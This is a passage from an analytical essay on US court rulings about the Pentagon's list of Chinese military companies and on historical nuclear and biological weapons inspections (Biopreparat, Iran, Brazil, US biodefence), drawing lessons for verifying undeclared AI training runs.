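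DJI did win on its last argument. The statute refers to a fusion contributor "to the Chinese defense industrial base", and both sides agreed that the Pentagon had to show such a contribution separately from the state help. The Pentagon's report had a section on this contribution, but officials redacted all but its heading in the public version. The district court upheld the finding using facts from elsewhere in the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court held that judges may assess only the reasons an agency gave, and nobody could tell whether the redacted reasons related to those facts. It sent the question back to the district court, which may examine the classified version. DJI stays on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

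The public evidence in the case is therefore about what the Chinese state gave DJI, while the evidence about what DJI gave China's defence industry is secret. The secret evidence matters more for judging a company's intent, because a company that takes a subsidy may want only the money.

The June 2026 list gives further grounds for listing DJI, including a direct affiliation with the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. That could be a much closer tie than a technology award, but the court did not assess whether the facts support the alleged affiliation.

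### Hesai's appeal

Four days after the DJI decision, the same appeals court reversed the Hesai ruling. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the listing both harmed Hesai's reputation and barred it from certain government contracts, so the Constitution required the Pentagon to show Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. The court did not consider whether the evidence against Hesai was sufficient. DJI had lost its own procedural claim because it argued instead that the listing largely shut it out of its industry, which was hard for the market leader to maintain.

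The Pentagon had defended its secrecy by arguing that companies that knew a listing was coming might hide their ties by creating new entities or concealing their owners. That fear is reasonable in general, but the court saw no reason to expect such evasion from Hesai, because it was publicly traded and the Pentagon had already listed it once.

The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the designation in force. So the 2025 ruling no longer stands as a judgment that the evidence was sufficient, but the court did not rule on appeal that the evidence was weak.

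| Ruling | What the Pentagon relied on | What the court made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, March 2021 | Investment in 5G and AI, and an award to the founder | Too little to show affiliation |
| Hesai, July 2025 | State help, the industry ministry, an enterprise zone and military advertising | Sufficient, but the ruling was later reversed |
| WuXi AppTec, 7 August 2026 | A fund's shares and outside laboratory work | The Pentagon probably misread its sources |
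| DJI, 14 August 2026 | A state honour and a secret finding on contribution | Accepted the first and sent the second back |
| Hesai appeal, 18 August 2026 | The same evidence as in 2025 | Not considered, because the procedure was unfair |

### How much a ruling can show

A company's loss in one of these cases proves little about the company. Judges ask whether the Pentagon had evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept", and according to the DJI opinion, they may uphold a finding even if they would have decided differently themselves. They defer even more on national security. A court could therefore uphold a listing that it thought was probably wrong.

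A company that wins in court may still have close military ties. Boasberg found only that the Pentagon's stated reasons did not match its sources, not that WuXi was harmless. If officials had known of a real weapons project but left it out of their report, he could not have relied on it to uphold the listing. The rulings are more useful for checking facts, such as who owned what and who ran which study, than for determining what a company is really doing.

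Since the 2024 amendments, the law has expressly allowed the Pentagon to show classified material to the judge without showing it to the company. The strongest evidence of a military tie may well be classified, in which case published opinions make the government's case look weaker than it is. But a company can't correct a mistake in evidence it isn't allowed to see. In the WuXi case, the government pointed to no classified evidence, and the mistake came to light because the company could read the page that the Pentagon had misread.

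The statute also concerns a company's status. A judge decides whether the company has the relationships that Congress listed, and its purpose rarely matters. The test on state help includes the word "knowingly", but a company can knowingly accept a subsidy without having a military aim. No judge in these cases had to decide whether a company intended to do forbidden work or to hide a training run.

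### The same tests with the countries swapped

Applying the statute's tests to an American company shows how little the status implies. Suppose China adopted Section 1260H word for word, swapping only the names of the two countries and their institutions, and assessed OpenAI under it.

| Test, with the countries swapped | Would OpenAI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The US armed forces own or control the company | No |
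| It is in "close formal or informal association" with them | Yes. It has Pentagon contracts, ChatGPT is in the Maven targeting system, and its engineers may work inside combatant commands |
| It knowingly receives help through a science programme that military planners started | Perhaps. The Pentagon's AI office agreed to pay it for prototypes, which is a purchase more than a subsidy |
| It holds an official permit for secret military work | Probably, since it supplies classified networks |
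| It is affiliated with a ministry that oversees both software and the arms industry | No clear American counterpart |
| It has premises in a fusion enterprise zone | No clear American counterpart |
| It contributes to the defence industry | Very likely |
| It operates in China, directly or indirectly | Doubtful, since it does not offer its products there |

The last test might keep OpenAI off the list, but for reasons unrelated to whether the company is military. OpenAI easily meets the definition itself, which requires only one close association with the armed forces. The Pentagon and OpenAI have confirmed much of the evidence, which is more specific than anything in Alibaba's published entry. OpenAI would also qualify through the armed forces directly, rather than through two civilian or partly civilian bodies as Alibaba does. Anthropic might have qualified too, even while the Pentagon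 was excluding its products under a designation that a judge struck down in August (Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful*, 2026).

An American official could fairly reply that the list exists to protect the Pentagon's supply chain, not to detect secret projects. An army has good reason to avoid buying from a company close to a rival's army, whatever the company intends, and China's army would be just as entitled to refuse ChatGPT. This argument supports the list as a purchasing rule, but an official who makes it also concedes that a listing is not meant as evidence of prohibited intent.

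On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon released its list, China's commerce and finance ministries announced export and procurement measures against 56 American entities, probably in response (Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026). If the ministries later designated OpenAI an "American military company", a court applying the American standard would probably find enough evidence for the designation in the Pentagon's own announcements, none of which concern an undeclared training run.

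## Nuclear and biological programmes whose purpose later became known

Nuclear and biological treaties are about half a century old, and defectors, inspectors and official admissions have revealed much of what some suspected programmes were doing. By contrast, there is not yet an agreement on training runs for an AI developer to break, and the judges in the 1260H cases did not have to decide what a company was doing with its military ties.

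Four of these programmes cover the possible combinations of a visible or hidden military tie with prohibited or permitted work.

| | Prohibited work | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible military tie** | Iran's nuclear research before 2004 | US Army biodefence laboratories |
| **Hidden military tie** | The Soviet organisation Biopreparat | The Brazilian navy's uranium enrichment before 1987 |

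Two of the entries, Iran and Brazil, fit only roughly. Iran hid some of its military links behind private companies, but inspectors learned of others early on. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries give up nuclear weapons, allows members to enrich uranium if they declare it. Brazil did not join until 1998, and in the 1980s it had not promised to declare any enrichment.

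### The ministry behind Biopreparat

The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Biopreparat was officially civilian, and many of its plants did make veterinary and medical products, some for export. But Smithson, who has interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) that a directorate of the defence ministry funded the organisation, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. About 30,000 of its employees worked on the weapons programme.

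Analysts who looked only for openly military laboratories would have missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five microbiological facilities under the defence ministry and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, so only about one in eleven was openly military. Smithson puts the number of military institutes at about a dozen, which would still be a minority.

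The military sites did attract suspicion. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. American intelligence reports in the 1980s concluded that at least seven military facilities belonged to a weapons programme. The programme did exist, but the CIA's head of arms control said such estimates had little credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times".

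Western leaders took up the matter only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. David Kelly (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, reports that in January 1991 an American and British team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. The long negotiations beforehand had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

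Further visits in October 1993 and January 1994, which a written answer in the UK Parliament confirms, produced more physical evidence. Kelly lists large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, stricter containment than the current work needed, and space for weapons-filling equipment. The inspectors found that the equipment did not match their hosts' explanations, and they did not need to know who funded Biopreparat to see this.

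President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have since called it strictly defensive, and that the Soviet documents remain classified. Russia agreed in September 1992 to visits to its non-military biological sites, but it refused to open the military ones and the arrangement collapsed. Historians know a good deal about Biopreparat's past, but the current work of Russia's military institutes is still in dispute.

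### What inspectors found in Iran

The military ties of Iran's nuclear programme were among inspectors' concerns from the start. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) says that since 2002 the agency had become increasingly concerned about undisclosed nuclear work "involving military related organizations". One such organisation was the Physics Research Centre, founded in 1989, which Iran said advised the defence ministry on nuclear attacks and accidents. Iran had also admitted that bodies linked to the ministry took part in some nuclear activities it had failed to declare.

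The defence ministry's involvement was a reasonable ground for suspicion, because the defence ministry of a country that has renounced nuclear weapons has few lawful reasons to process uranium in secret. But the International Atomic Energy Agency did not rely on that alone. It had more than a thousand pages of documents from one member state, information from more than ten others, satellite images, purchasing records and interviews, including one with a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. In May 2008 the agency could not yet show Iran that a project to obtain uranium was linked to a project to fit a new payload into a missile. It could do so only after seeing further documents.

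In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency judged its information on Iran's nuclear programme credible overall. It concluded that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might be continuing. Iran said the documents behind these findings were forged.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device. Some activities continued afterwards, including computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, but the agency had no credible signs of such work after 2009. It judged that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. It also found no credible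 sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with this work.

By then, the two sides largely agreed about the ties. Iran confirmed much of what the agency had learned about the organisations' structure but denied that they formed a weapons programme.

The defence ministry's involvement gave inspectors a reason to question Iran's work on explosives, but Iran said the work had conventional military uses. It said it had developed a way of setting off explosives at many points at once for conventional munitions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted that the technique has a few uses besides nuclear weapons. When inspectors asked about computer models of explosions, Iran said it could not discuss them because they had conventional military uses.

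Physical inspection was not always conclusive either. The agency suspected that a building at the Parchin military complex had held a chamber for testing explosives, and asked for access in February 2012. Satellite images then showed workers covering the building, replacing parts of it, demolishing five others nearby and scraping the ground. When the agency's head went inside in September 2015, he found no chamber. Samples did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for explosives, but they did not prove the agency's suspicion. The agency said the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

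Uranium measurements also have margins of error. At one laboratory in 2011, inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less material than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared, a gap of about 7 per cent. The agency later re-evaluated the evidence and concluded that the possible discrepancy was within the normal uncertainty of such accounting. It also judged that the amount of any nuclear material available to the suspected weapons programme would have been within that uncertainty.

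The 2015 report dealt with a list of old questions, and governments went on arguing about Iran's aims after it came out.

### The Brazilian navy's centrifuges

Brazil's armed forces also worked on nuclear technology in secret. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, President João Figueiredo approved a covert programme in the late 1970s, alongside the civilian one that Brazil was building with West German help. According to *Brazil's First Steps Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2004), from the commercial intelligence firm RANE, the navy built centrifuges to enrich uranium (raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), the army worked on reactors for making plutonium, and the air force worked on weapons design and a test site.

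Anyone who discovered this programme in 1985 would have had good reason to suspect that Brazil wanted a bomb. If RANE is right about the air force, some Brazilian officers did want the option. But the navy, which ran the only successful project, also wanted fuel for submarine reactors, a military use of uranium that the NPT permits.

Brazil's navy announced in September 1987 that it had enriched uranium. NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that the navy's scientists built their first centrifuge in 1981 and had allegedly made several kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2 per cent. RANE gives a figure of 20 per cent on a laboratory scale. The difference matters because 1.2 per cent is barely above natural uranium, while 20 per cent is well on the way to the roughly 93 per cent that weapons designers prefer. The navy's pilot plant at Aramar, which opened in 1988, was meant to enrich uranium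 to no more than 5 per cent.

Brazil eventually renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank. Inspectors could then check how far a plant enriched its uranium and where the uranium went, whether or not the navy owned the plant. These inspections gave foreign governments much better evidence of the programme's purpose than they could have got by studying the navy's role.

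The Carnegie Endowment still thought that some in the military had nuclear ambitions, because the army had tried to revive a research reactor and the navy had returned to its submarine programme in 2000. They may have, but a navy that wants nuclear submarines would restart a submarine programme whether or not it also wanted a bomb.

The submarine creates a more serious problem for inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* points out that Brazil might withdraw naval fuel from routine inspection for a military but non-explosive purpose, and that it would be hard to agree on how to do this. Moura (2024), a retired Brazilian naval officer writing in a navy journal, reports that Brazil was still negotiating with the IAEA in November 2024. While the fuel was withdrawn, inspectors would see less and foreign governments would have to rely more on trust in the navy.

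### Where biodefence ends

The US Army's biological laboratories are openly military. The main ones are the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army developed germ weapons at both sites until President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969. The United States then destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists.

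Soviet officials doubted, or claimed to doubt, that Nixon had ended American work on offensive biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that the KGB had said to all of them that the American work continued and that the Soviet Union had to match it. The KGB's leaders probably knew this was false. Still, Zilinskas thinks distrust of Nixon's decision was an important reason for the new Soviet programme, which violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

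In December 1991 a Soviet team visited Fort Detrick, Dugway and two other sites, where it saw derelict lines for filling weapons, partly dismantled aerosol chambers, some remaining capacity to produce agents, and test grids that still worked. Moscow concluded that the United States had kept a mothballed biological weapons capability. Kelly, a British weapons inspector, dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match Western concerns about Biopreparat.

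Kelly is probably right, but the Soviet list resembles the one Western inspectors made in Russia. Aerosol chambers were evidence against Biopreparat, but Fort Detrick had them too. The two cases differed mainly in the condition and history of the equipment. Much of the American equipment was dilapidated, and the United States had openly admitted what it was for.

Some of the later criticism came from Americans with long experience of the subject. *Biodefense crossing the line* (Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel, 2016), written in about 2004, responds to an Army officer's talk about a planned national biodefence centre at Fort Detrick. The three feared that some of the centre's tasks might cross from defence into offence. James Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, and Richard Spertzel had worked at the Army's own institute.

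*United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* raises a concern about threat assessment, which means studying how an enemy might attack in order to prepare for it. In one example, scientists at Los Alamos simulated a smallpox release in a city. The results helped officials compare mass vaccination with vaccination of selected groups, but in principle an attacker could learn from them too. A simulation is a long way from a weapon, but making a more dangerous germ to test a vaccine would be harder to classify as defensive or offensive.

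The Biological Weapons Convention does not clearly define where defensive work ends. Its list of banned activities omits research, and whether a state may hold a germ depends on whether the type and quantity have a peaceful justification. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) identified 21 measures that might help to check this, but governments have never added routine inspections to the treaty. It is public knowledge that the Army runs its laboratories, but this does not settle the argument about where defence ends.

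### Why the four cases give no error rate

It would be a mistake to calculate from the table how often a military tie points to a violation. One of the two prohibited programmes had a visible tie, and so did one of the two permitted ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(1 ÷ 2) ÷ (1 ÷ 2) = 1

which seems to show that ties carry no information. But the ratio comes out at 1 because the table has one case in each cell, and it would do so for any four programmes chosen in this way. A real error rate would require a list of all the programmes that analysts might have suspected, including the dull ones that nobody wrote about. It would also require the violations that nobody has discovered, and a hidden tie makes those harder to find.

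Iraq comes slightly closer to providing a count of right and wrong judgements, because inspectors later visited many of the sites that American and allied intelligence had assessed before the 1991 Gulf War. According to Smithson, analysts looked for signs such as multiple fences, guard towers, air defences and air-handling equipment. They were basically right about two sites, Salman Pak and Al Taji. They wrongly identified two others as producers of germ weapons, and the coalition also destroyed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with the programme. Analysts missed Al Hakam, the main production site, even though it was heavily guarded. They knew of Al Daura, a civilian vaccine plant with little security, but did not identify it as a weapons site, although Iraq had converted fermenters there to make botulinum toxin.

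That makes two correct identifications, three false alarms and two misses. The figures don't give a general rate, because the sites are still only those that came up in a war, but they show that judging a site by its military appearance can lead to both kinds of error.

In 2002 American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq again had an active biological weapons programme. Investigators found none after the invasion. The claim about mobile laboratories rested on a single defector, who was wrong. Pasechnik was also a defector, but inspectors could visit the Soviet institutes he described and see whether the equipment was there.

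### What carries over to AI

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and swab walls for traces of it. AI inspectors would lack this kind of evidence, because a finished training run leaves no such residue on the chips and the operator can delete the model and the logs. They could count chips much as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods, but they could not learn from the count what the chips had computed in the past.

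Nuclear work also involves far fewer organisations than AI development. By 2011 Iran had declared 15 nuclear facilities and nine other sites, all in hospitals, that used nuclear material. Few organisations enrich uranium, and most do it for power stations, so a military operator stands out. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of lawful enrichment programmes had a military operator, the likelihood ratio of that tie could be as high as 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. The limit for a Pentagon contract among the leading American AI developers was 1.25. Suspicion of Iran's defence ministry is therefore a poor precedent for treating an AI company's software sales to an army as suspicious.

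Biological programmes are a closer comparison for AI than nuclear ones, although a large AI cluster is easier to find than a germ laboratory. The most useful clue at Biopreparat was equipment that exceeded what the stated work required, and a similar mismatch might be a useful clue in AI. If a company says it runs a small chatbot but operates 50,000 advanced chips, the difference needs explaining, regardless of who its customers are.

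Insiders were decisive in the Soviet case and might be in an AI case. Smithson describes secrecy levels under which new recruits studied a germ without being told that the results would go into weapons, and few people knew the full scope of the work even at their own institute. Engineers on a very large training run would at least know that it was large, but they might not know whether their employer had declared it. A whistleblowing scheme would therefore work better if every declaration were public or if staff could check it confidentially.

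Delay would hamper inspectors more in AI than it did at Parchin. Iran had three and a half years to rebuild and clean the site, and satellites still recorded the work. An AI company could erase a training run's files in an afternoon with no activity visible from outside. Inspectors would therefore need records of chip activity from before anyone became suspicious.

Military secrecy obstructed inspectors in Russia and Iran, and it may yet obstruct inspections of Brazil's naval fuel. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would have the same weakness. Inspectors would know that the army used a building but could not tell whether it was hiding a forbidden training run there.

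Commercial secrecy also complicated inspections. When Russian inspectors asked to visit two sites of the American drug company Pfizer in 1994, the company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. AI developers would probably object at least as strongly, because their most valuable secrets are on the machines that inspectors would want to examine.

A visit can also clear a company. In March 1994 a Russian team visited Evans Medical in Liverpool because Russia suspected the company of making anthrax. Evans Medical did have a military tie, since it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, but another agency had made the vaccine elsewhere. According to Kelly, the company handled the requests for access comfortably and showed that it had never done prohibited work at the site. An AI company under similar suspicion could admit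 visitors just as readily, but to show what it had used its computers for over the past year, it would need records that the visitors had reason to trust.
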